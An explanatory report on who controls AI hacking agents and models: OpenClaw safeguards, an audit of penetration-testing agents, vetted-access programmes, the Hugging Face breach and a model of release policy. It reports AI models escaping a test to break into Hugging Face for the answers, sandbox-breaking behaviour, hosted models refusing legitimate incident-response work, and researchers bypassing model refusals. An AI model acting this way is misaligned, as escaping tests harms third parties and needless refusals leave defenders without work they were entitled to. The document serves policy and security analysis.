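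OpenClaw recommends the latest model of the best tier for any agent that can run tools. It advises anyone who must use a smaller model to turn on the sandbox, restrict file access and disable web browsing unless they tightly control what the agent reads. This advice is sound on the whole, but the top model isn't always the most resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models. In coding tasks, 9.26% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and only 0.3% against the cheaper Sonnet 5. Injection detectors reduced the rate for Fable to 2.05%. Anthropic runs such detectors in many of its own products, but an owner who connects Fable to OpenClaw shouldn't assume they are included.

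### The owner can remove all of it

All of these safeguards run on a computer that the owner controls. The owner can turn off the sandbox, approve every command in advance or ignore the audit. OpenClaw documents the settings that bypass its protections, for use in debugging. Because the software is open source, the owner can also edit the code to remove any limit that has no off switch, so the hard limits restrain the model and outsiders only as long as the owner keeps them in place.

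That is enough to protect most owners, but it can't stop an owner from using the agent to attack somebody else. If the model provider closes that owner's account, they can connect another model.

### Anthropic's limits on third-party agents

In 2026 Anthropic restricted OpenClaw's access to its models for commercial reasons. Many users had been running the agent on a flat-rate Claude subscription, which cost far less than paying for each request through Anthropic's API. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its terms in February to prohibit this. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 4 April Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering use through OpenClaw, and said it would extend the rule to all third-party agent tools in the following weeks.

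Anthropic's stated reasons were about capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that the company cited unsustainable demand. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that its email to subscribers mentioned capacity constraints and the priority of its core products. An agent that works all day uses far more computing power than a person typing questions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) adds that AI companies want control over how people use their models.

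Owners could still connect Claude to OpenClaw if they paid by usage, and Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. But some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web. The Forrester writer, a heavy user, put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day and found it unacceptable. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

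The restriction also gave owners a reason to replace the model. In late March, before the April cut-off, the model-sharing company Hugging Face invited affected users to switch to open-weight models, either hosted or on their own hardware. Its post, *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), promised that this would usually cost a fraction as much. The switch would often also be less safe. In Shan and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw blocked 83% of attacks with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 28% with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. An owner who switched to save money would have needed the sandbox and the allowlists more than before.

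Anthropic partly reversed course in May. Subscribers could again use their paid plans with third-party agents, but that use drew on a separate monthly credit instead of the plan's normal allowance, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. OpenAI had kept its subscriptions open to third-party agents when Anthropic changed its terms in February, and was now trying to win over Anthropic's heavy users.

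## Penetration-testing agents: freely copied tools and vetted models

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The testers agree with the system's owner on what they may attack, then report how they got in. An automated scan only lists possible flaws, but testers exploit them to show which ones an attacker could use. Researchers and companies now build AI agents that do much of this work.

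A penetration tester takes many of the same steps as a criminal breaking into the same system, but with the system owner's permission. That permission is usually a signed document, and an agent can't tell whether it is genuine. OpenClaw's safeguards mainly help an agent's owner who wants them, but with a penetration-testing agent, the person who most needs protection may be a stranger whose system the user wants to attack.

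Older testing tools have fixed abilities. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, gains a new attack only when somebody writes it. An agent's code mostly connects a model to tools like this, and the model chooses what to try next. Happe, Cito and Wachter explain in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that a better model makes the agent more capable without any work by the agent's developer, who also can't veto the change. Cochise, an agent that Happe and Cito built, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models released around November 2025.

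Researchers often justify publishing an agent by saying that it works too poorly to help a criminal. That may be true when they publish it, but users can later run the same code with a better model.

### An audit of 54 research prototypes

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines how researchers who build penetration-testing agents deal with the risk of misuse. The current version, from 2026, covers 54 prototypes. Happe and Cito selected 35 from the 215 results of a search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19 from 186 papers that cited one of two early, influential papers in the field. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that uses a language model to carry out attacks, and report results from running it. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits (code that takes advantage of a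 flaw).

Happe and Cito drew eleven criteria from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored each paper on these criteria and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

In 31 papers (57%), the researchers acknowledged dual use, meaning that someone could use their agent for harm as well as for defence. Researchers reported a concrete mitigation in only 8 papers (15%). Four of these mitigations consisted of withholding the code or restricting access to it, and the others included explaining how to detect an AI attacker.

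The size of this gap depends on what counts as a mitigation. Counting generic security advice raises the number of papers from 8 to 17. Happe and Cito also calculated a very charitable upper bound of 38 papers, which assumes that everyone who said nothing about releasing code was withholding it for safety. That assumption seems too generous, since researchers have other reasons not to publish code, such as the work of tidying it up.

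Researchers published the full code of 21 prototypes (39%), and attack prompts but not the full code for another 6. They said they were withholding the code or limiting access for security reasons in only 4 papers (7%), and did not mention availability in the other 23. Researchers who released code or prompts were usually aware of the risk. They acknowledged dual use in 70% of those papers, compared with 44% of the rest.

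Only nine papers discussed how future models would affect the prototype, mostly to say that it would perform better. Just two of them added that better models would also increase the potential for abuse. Given what happened with Cochise, this is probably the most serious omission in the set.

The audit measures what researchers reported, so it would miss a team's private warning to a model provider. Happe and Cito were also auditing their own work, because they wrote one of the two early papers they started from.

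### Why the safeguards protected the experiment

In 49 of the papers (91%), researchers described some protection for their experiment. They ran the agent in a sandbox, asked a person to confirm its commands, or told it in the prompt which machines it could attack. These measures help prevent accidents, such as an agent leaving the test network and attacking somebody else's server. But someone who downloads the code to commit a crime can remove the sandbox, approve every command and name a different target.

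Institutional review may explain part of this. An experiment on an isolated network with no human participants typically doesn't trigger an ethics review, so nobody outside the team has to ask what later users might do with the agent. The six conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements, and one of them, USENIX Security, requires researchers to list their mitigations or any risks they left unmitigated. But Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist, because researchers can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms. They want conferences to ask specifically how researchers will release their code and what they have done to help defenders.

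Researchers in nine papers also got around a model's refusals, and none reported telling the provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a normal by-product of the work. Without these reports, providers miss information that could help them improve their safeguards.

### CAI and Villager: what authors control after release

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is Alias Robotics' free framework for building security agents. It supports more than 300 models, hosted and local. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, the company says it published the code because it doesn't want advanced security tools to belong only to states and well-funded companies, and because it believes AI companies understate how well their models can hack. It also asks users not to commit cybercrime and to "Pentest for good instead."

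By September 2025, GitHub users had made 472 forks of CAI, which are copies of the code under their own accounts, according to Ecosyste.ms. Alias Robotics can still improve its own version, and anyone who chooses to update will get new safeguards. It can also stop publishing the code, but it can't delete other people's copies or stop their owners from removing CAI's guardrails against prompt injection and dangerous commands. It can't cut off the model either, because it supplies no API keys by default and tells users to bring their own or host a model themselves.

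The company has more control over customers of its paid edition. According to its *CAI* page, Alias Robotics gives subscribers access to its own security models, hosted on its servers, and to features at least six months before the free version gets them. It could refuse a subscriber's requests to those models. It also sells an edition that runs entirely on the customer's premises, even without an internet connection. To control how customers use that edition, the company would have to rely mainly on the contract.

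It is less clear that Villager's developer wants to restrain anyone. Cyberspike, a group based in China, released this penetration-testing agent on 23 July 2025 through the Python Package Index, the main public library of Python software. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) records 10,030 downloads in roughly the first two months, and The Hacker News soon reported nearly 11,000. The number of users is probably smaller, because one person or an automated system can download a package many times.

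Regalado and Rousseau fear that criminals will widely adopt Villager, as they did Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool. They work for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, and they showed that Villager was easy to get, not that criminals had used it in a particular attack. But they also found that an earlier Cyberspike product contained a known program for spying on and controlling other people's computers. Villager works with DeepSeek's open-weight models, so no single provider could cut it off.

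Criminals have used other free testing tools. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker targeting Fortinet security devices used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform. But attackers don't always need a specialised tool. Happe and colleagues mention an attack on Thailand's finance ministry that used Hermes, a general-purpose open-source agent like OpenClaw. Withholding one more testing agent may therefore make little difference to what criminals can do.

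### Vetted access to the model

As long as a copied tool depends on a hosted model, the model's provider can still restrain the person using it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic reports almost the same score for both on a test of scientific research, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap is presumably much larger in security work, but Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores for the security tests.

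Security users apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which also relaxes the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models. It has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
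| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

A penetration-testing firm needs Red Team Access. Anthropic verifies the business and the applicant, who needs government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm must then show a recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has existed for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

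A company's internal testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic relies on the team's word for this.

Anthropic also asks firms to attest that they have security controls, including background checks, phishing-resistant logins and company-managed devices. An approved account would be valuable to a criminal, so these controls protect the public as well as the customer.

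An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October, listed reasons for turning an organisation away. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. An honest, competent firm could therefore be turned away because of where it operates or who its customers are.

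After approving users, Anthropic normally keeps their data to monitor for misuse. The default period for Mythos is 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags. Some customers are exempt from data retention, which protects confidential work but leaves less evidence if Anthropic later needs to investigate. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier.

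Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm can also lose access if it uses the programme to serve customers without separate approval. Anthropic can enforce these rules whichever agent the firm uses, so it could cut off an abusive user of CAI even though Alias Robotics couldn't.

OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme for security users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for AI companies to control their most capable hacking models while still selling them. Selective access also gives those companies a say in which defenders get the best tools.

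Customers can lose a hosted model through no fault of their own. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. A security firm that depends on one hosted model needs a fallback, such as an open-weight model it runs itself.

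### When open-weight models are good enough

A criminal who downloads CAI today has three main options for the model. He can use Fable and try to get past its filters, try to obtain a vetted Mythos account, or run an open-weight model. Vetting restrains him only if each option is difficult or leaves him with a much weaker agent.

Fable uses the same model as Mythos, so getting past Fable's filters would be especially valuable. Vetting Mythos customers is therefore only as useful as the safeguards on Fable, which everyone can buy. Researchers in the audit got around the refusals of other models, mostly older ones, but this doesn't show that Fable's filters would fail. A criminal could also steal an approved customer's login, so Anthropic's device and password requirements matter too.

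Open-weight models are a more lasting problem. Happe and colleagues write that autonomous penetration testing needed the strongest hosted models until recently, but that newer research suggests small local models can be competitive. The two studies they cite cover only one step of an attack, in which an intruder who already has a limited account on a Linux computer gains full control of it. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a real campaign in which an attacker using Hermes with a DeepSeek model automated the search for vulnerable systems, but the fully autonomous break-in stalled at first. Open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are nevertheless improving at this work.

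*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". It also points out that an attacker doesn't need a very good agent. He can aim it at thousands of systems and ignore the failures. If an attempt costs *c* and a successful attack earns *v*, attacking is profitable on average when the chance of success is greater than *c*/*v*. With invented figures of $2 per attempt and $2,000 per success, the attacker breaks even if one attempt in a thousand works.

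A defender has only one set of systems to protect, and an agent that misses most of the flaws in them is a poor tester. Open-weight models will therefore be good enough for indiscriminate crime before they are good enough for thorough defence.

Vetting should best protect well-defended targets, where an attacker needs the strongest model. It probably does much less for neglected systems with well-known flaws. Even a temporary lead for hosted models gives defenders some time to patch.

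### Four ways to release a tool

Publishing everything lets other researchers check the results and improve the tool. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that open tools also make permissions, logs and guardrails easier for many defenders to inspect. The point is fair, though NVIDIA isn't a neutral judge because it contributes open models and research to that alliance. Publishing is most defensible when the agent adds little to what people can already do with CAI or Hermes. The author can't undo publication, so the risk estimate has to allow for much better models than the one in the paper.

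Leaving out the attack prompts withholds some of the expertise. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching penetration testing to students, and much of that teaching is in the prompts. Without them, a novice has more work to do, but a skilled user can write new ones, much as users of DialoGPT found substitutes for its missing code. Better models also need less instruction, so upgrading the model makes the agent more dangerous and makes withholding the prompts less effective. The six research teams that published prompts without the full code may have released the more useful part, because a modern coding model can rebuild the rest.

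Another option is to give the code only to people the author has checked. Anthropic does this with the tools it developed for Project Glasswing, its programme for helping organisations find flaws in their software. It releases them on request to trusted security teams, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic already has staff who vet customers, whereas two academics would struggle to check hundreds of strangers. They could reasonably share code with reviewers and laboratories they know. An approved person could still pass the code on, as with model weights.

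Zhuo and colleagues propose a stricter version of this, in which developers test each version of an agent and restrict the most capable ones more tightly. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks. Developers would use the agents' findings to write patches and to train separate defensive agents that they could release. Most academic teams don't have the money and secure facilities this would need. The defensive agents might also cause harm, since an agent that finds flaws for its owner to fix can also find them for an attacker.

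Running the agent as a hosted service gives its author the most control, including the choice of model. The author can also require customers to prove that they control the target, for instance by placing a specified file on the website before a test begins. Customers can't remove this check, as they could if they downloaded the code. However, the author has to pay for servers and support, and customers have to trust another company with a list of their security weaknesses.

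The model's supplier may also restrict the service. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, where the seller's staff operate the model and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model under the seller's access. Some third-party platforms let each user apply for vetted access individually, which may be more practical for an interactive testing agent.

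Whatever authors release, they should say what they can't guarantee. Happe and colleagues recommend publishing a safety review that covers which actions the tool will refuse, which it may fail to refuse because the model can change, and how someone could modify it. They also advise testing with at least two models, including the strongest the author can get, because results with a weak model are a poor guide to what users will be able to do a year later.

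### The objection from small defenders

The main objection to restricting these tools is that it shuts out the people who most need cheap security testing. In 39 of the 54 audited papers, researchers justified their agent by citing the shortage of testers or the need to make security more widely available. A small clinic can rarely afford a professional penetration test but might be able to afford an agent. Criminals can avoid the application process by running an open-weight model.

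Anthropic has answered part of this objection. Its generally available models can review code and help patch known flaws without special approval, and individuals on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work. A clinic could also hire an approved managed service without being vetted itself.

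The access rules still exclude or delay some small defenders. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, and a new firm may have to wait a year unless it has a recognised credential. Even a well-known company can find that a hosted model refuses defensive work. This happened to Hugging Face after a breach in July 2026, and it turned to an open-weight model.

The objection is stronger against restricting a tool's code than against restricting the best models. If an author withholds one more testing agent, a small firm may lose something useful, while a criminal can use Hermes or CAI instead. The criminal would find it much harder to replace a model that only a few companies can build. So for most research prototypes, it seems reasonable to publish the code and leave the stricter checks to the companies that host the strongest models. The exception is an agent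 that makes small open-weight models much better at breaking into systems. Its users wouldn't need an account with any of those companies, so its author has the strongest reason to withhold the code.

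## The Hugging Face breach: what restrictions cost defenders

A filter that stops attackers from using a hosted model can also stop people responding to an attack. This happened to the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed later that month that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done, but the hosted models it tried first refused much of the work.

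### The log that hosted models refused

The responders had to search a log of more than 17,000 events to find out which credentials the intruder had touched and to separate the actions that did damage from decoys. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), most of the actions had failed, so the few that mattered were scattered among thousands of others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the team used AI agents to read the whole log and reconstruct the timeline. This took hours instead of the usual days.

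The team first connected these agents to leading models through commercial APIs. The agents had to submit large amounts of real attack material, including the intruder's commands, the code it had used to exploit flaws, and traces of the channel it used to control machines. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The two are hard to tell apart from the text alone, because an attacker whose script has failed might paste in the same commands and ask what went wrong. The team then completed the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

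Accounts of the incident disagree about whose models refused. The disclosure of 16 July names no provider, and early coverage by Fortune (2026) described an unnamed American model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) still calls the providers unnamed, although it covers events up to the end of September. But Hugging Face had identified one on 27 July in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Forlini quotes the timeline as naming Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Other providers' models may also have refused, since the first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural.

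### Why replacing the model solved the problem

The obstacle was in the hosted models or the filters around them, not in the team's analysis agents. A customer can't change the models or the filters in the middle of an incident. The team removed the obstacle by keeping its agents and pointing them at GLM-5.2. Willison notes that the model has a very permissive MIT licence, so the team didn't need anyone's permission.

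Running the model locally also kept the log private. The log contained references to stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked, and sending it to a hosted model would have put them on another company's servers. That was a good reason to use a local model even if no hosted model had refused.

The remedy depended on Hugging Face having suitable hardware and staff who could set up a large model quickly, and many victims have neither. Commey points out that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it. A small hospital can therefore download the weights but can't use them. The hospital could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but then it would have to send its log to an outsider.

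It is hard to say how much the refusals hindered the defenders. Commey notes that nobody has estimated how often the models refused or how long it would have taken to get an exception, and that Hugging Face reported no matched comparison between GLM-5.2 and another model. The effect was probably modest, because the team found a substitute and still finished within hours. A company without one might have spent days reading the log while the intruder still held working credentials.

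Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Four days later, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turned the advice into a practical guide for company security teams. Hugging Face benefits when companies adopt open models, but the advice is still sound because defenders should find out what a model will refuse before an emergency.

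David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded more broadly that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But attackers can use those Chinese models too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

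Sacks is right that withholding a model does little to hinder an attacker who already has an equally good one, but some attackers have no such model.

### What has changed for incident responders

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. The programme will help companies that apply before they are attacked. But the models that Hugging Face named as refusing were made by Anthropic.

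Anthropic has made its safeguards less restrictive for everyone. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm. But the figure covers requests in general, so a responder can't tell from it whether Fable would now read a log full of live attack code.

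Responders can also apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but even its two-day target for a decision is slow for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a victim who applied on discovering a similar attack could spend much of the most urgent period waiting for a decision.

Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders the provider has identified. The provider would authorise them for one incident, give them an isolated workspace, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and review the case afterwards. It would also have to test the system against stolen credentials, because an intruder who controls a company's accounts could pose as its response team and ask for the safeguards to be lifted.

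Providers have limited commercial reason to build this. A provider earns money from controlled access but doesn't bear the damage that continues while a responder looks for another model, so Commey argues that it may restrict its models more than is good for society. Open release can lead to too little restriction, because the developer gains users and influence while misuse harms other people.

Governments have made a similar mistake with older security tools. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues describe how such controls hindered routine work, including sharing details of software flaws across borders and running international bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. After researchers and large technology companies protested, the United States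 declined to implement the rule as written, and its scope was later narrowed. That correction took years, but an AI provider can adjust a filter much faster if it learns which legitimate requests the filter is blocking.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Commey's paper, first written in July 2026, models the wider problem mathematically. A laboratory must decide whether to release an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, other people will look for a substitute. They may build one, steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor to release something similar. Withholding the model delays only those who can't find a substitute quickly.

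Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems, often with little money.

Let T_i be the time in years until group *i* obtains an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that T_i follows an exponential distribution with rate λ_i, so a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one in the next month, however long it has already been looking. The average wait is 1/λ_i years, so a higher λ_i means a faster search.

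The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λ_i · *t*), where exp is the exponential function. Its chance of having one is therefore 1 − exp(−λ_i · *t*). If *q* measures how useful the capability is to the group, its expected capability without a release is

*q* · (1 − exp(−λ_i · *t*)).

If the laboratory releases the model immediately, the group has the full *q*. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives what the release adds at time *t*:

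*q* · exp(−λ_i · *t*).

Commey's baseline rates are 0.70 a year for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries. The table shows their effect after one year, with the same *q* for every group. It sets the rate for opportunistic attackers close to zero, assuming they have almost no other route to the capability.

| Group | Rate per year (λ) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds at one year |
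|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50*q* |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39*q* |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 0% | Nearly *q* |

At these rates, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders the most dangerous attackers. Counting only the attackers that restriction stops would miss this harm. But opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, since they get almost the whole capability at once.

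The first comparison also depends on the model being equally useful to each group. If it is more than about 1.28 times as useful to sophisticated adversaries as to defenders, release adds more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders', even though the adversaries would have found a substitute sooner. In Commey's full baseline, the capability is worth 1.10 to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. Release then adds 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.47 for the defenders, a much smaller gap than in the table.

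Judging whether a release does more good than harm also requires estimating how much good or harm each group would do with the added capability. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. In the table, defenders gain 0.50 units and sophisticated adversaries gain 0.39, which leaves a net benefit of 0.11. Opportunistic attackers gain a full unit, so release does more good than harm at one year only if a unit in their hands does less than about 11% as much harm as it does in sophisticated adversaries' hands. This threshold doesn't account for any harm from being unable to take the weights back.

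Opportunistic attackers may well be that much less effective, since many lack the skill to exploit a strong model. But there are also far more of them, and a capable agent can supply some of the missing skill. The argument that restriction mainly hurts defenders is therefore weakest for attackers who would never have looked for a substitute model.

### Giving defenders the model first

A laboratory can try to let defenders benefit first by giving the model to selected defenders and releasing it publicly later. Anthropic took the first of these steps in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues say this gave defenders a head start before attackers had similarly capable models. GLM-5.3, which is comparably able to build complete attacks, followed about five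 months after Mythos Preview.

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to write patches, test them and install them on the affected machines. The count of 10,000 measures only how many flaws were found. In July, the US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-assisted findings and pass them to the organisations that need them, but Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

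Commey's model gives the chance that a defender-first period works. T_P is the time until a typical selected defender has protection in place, which happens at rate μ (mu) and so takes 1/μ years on average. T_S is the time until sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, which happens at rate λ_S. Public release comes τ (tau) years after the start. The period works if T_P is less than both T_S and τ.

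Consider a short interval d*t* at time *t*. The chance that the defender finishes in that interval is μ · exp(−μ · *t*) · d*t*. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute is exp(−λ_S · *t*). If the two times are independent, the chance of both is the product, μ · exp(−(μ + λ_S) · *t*) · d*t*. Adding up these chances from time zero to τ gives

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S) · τ)).

The fraction on the left is the defender's chance of finishing first if there were no public release. The factor on the right is the chance that either the defender or the adversaries have finished by the release date.

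Suppose, using invented rates, that defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4), and the laboratory waits one year before public release. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the other factor is about 0.989. Multiplying them gives a chance of success of 0.110, or 11%. Waiting longer would hardly help, because the chance would be only one in nine even with no release. If the defenders could cut their average to three months, the chance would rise to about 50%.

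In that case a laboratory would do better to help defenders install patches than to extend the wait. Commey recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software, rather than to a date. This makes sense as long as somebody outside the laboratory can check the milestones. Otherwise a company that prefers to keep its model private could keep delaying release by citing unfinished patches.

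The formula is also optimistic in some ways. It describes one typical defender, but an attacker can look for the organisation that patched last. It doesn't account for patches that don't work, recipients who leak the model, or whether the laboratory chose the right recipients. A hospital left out of the programme is protected only by patches that others make, which it still has to install.

### What the assumed rates leave open

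Commey chose the baseline rates as illustrations and didn't estimate them from data. Some evidence suggests that substitutes now arrive faster. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 evaluations, the lag was six to ten months. If attackers' average wait equaled the newer lag, λ_S would be between 1.7 and 3, well above the baseline of 0.95. But the lag doesn't measure that wait, because an attacker still has to get the model running and may need one that is good at a different task.

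The same evidence is a problem for Commey's assumption that each group finds its substitute independently. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download the same file on the same day. A release like that reduces how much the withheld model would add for every group that can use the substitute, including opportunistic attackers who can rent it from a careless host. The groups may not benefit equally, because some need much longer than others to get a downloaded model working.

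Commey compares four policies over a longer period by assigning numbers to their benefits and harms: permanently controlled access, defender-first release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy does best under some assumptions. Minimal restrictions do best when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards then prevent little harm but still hinder legitimate work. As misuse increases, open weights with safeguards do best, and then defender-first release. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

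Default safeguards do well in this comparison even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. In the baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Both figures matter a great deal, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that the loss to defenders can be much higher for some jobs. A safeguard that interferes slightly with most defensive work may almost completely block analysis of a live attack.

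With the baseline numbers, defender-first release wins narrowly, with a wait of 1.72 years before the public gets the weights. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because the wait is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allowed. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6%, defender-first release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and in 32.3% when Commey widened them.

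The hardest number to choose is the expected harm from losing control of the weights. Commey sets it at 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for those with minimal restrictions, in the same artificial units as the other costs. Nobody can measure this harm in advance, because it depends partly on what people will be able to do with the model years later, using better tools and further training.

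The laboratory in Commey's model also commits to its policy at the start, so the calculation leaves out the value of being able to learn and change course. A real laboratory can loosen its restrictions the next day if it finds they are blocking too many defenders. But if it publishes the weights and then finds that it underestimated opportunistic attackers, it can't get the copies back.

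## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: customisation on the provider's servers

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still let customers fine-tune the model if it runs the training itself. OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. The company later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

Fine-tuning suits jobs where a company can show what it wants more easily than describe it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the example of Cosine, whose coding assistant learned from records of real software engineers at work. The firm that sells the hypothetical laboratory assistant might similarly fine-tune its model on protocols by experienced technicians.

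OpenAI is now closing the service, and nobody will be able to start a new job there from 6 January 2027.

### From upload to retirement

The laboratory firm starts with a file of example requests, each paired with the answer the firm wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50. Once the firm uploads the file, OpenAI can read everything in it and check for dangerous material, but the firm has to hand over protocols it may regard as trade secrets. OpenAI can also refuse the firm as a customer, or decline to offer the model the firm wants to train.

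The provider then screens the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how this works for OpenAI's models on Azure. An automated check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer is not charged and is told which categories caused the failure.

OpenAI rejects files too, sometimes for reasons that the customer can't work out. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had refused a file as unsafe, even though its public moderation tool had flagged nothing in the file and GPT-3.5 had trained on it without trouble.

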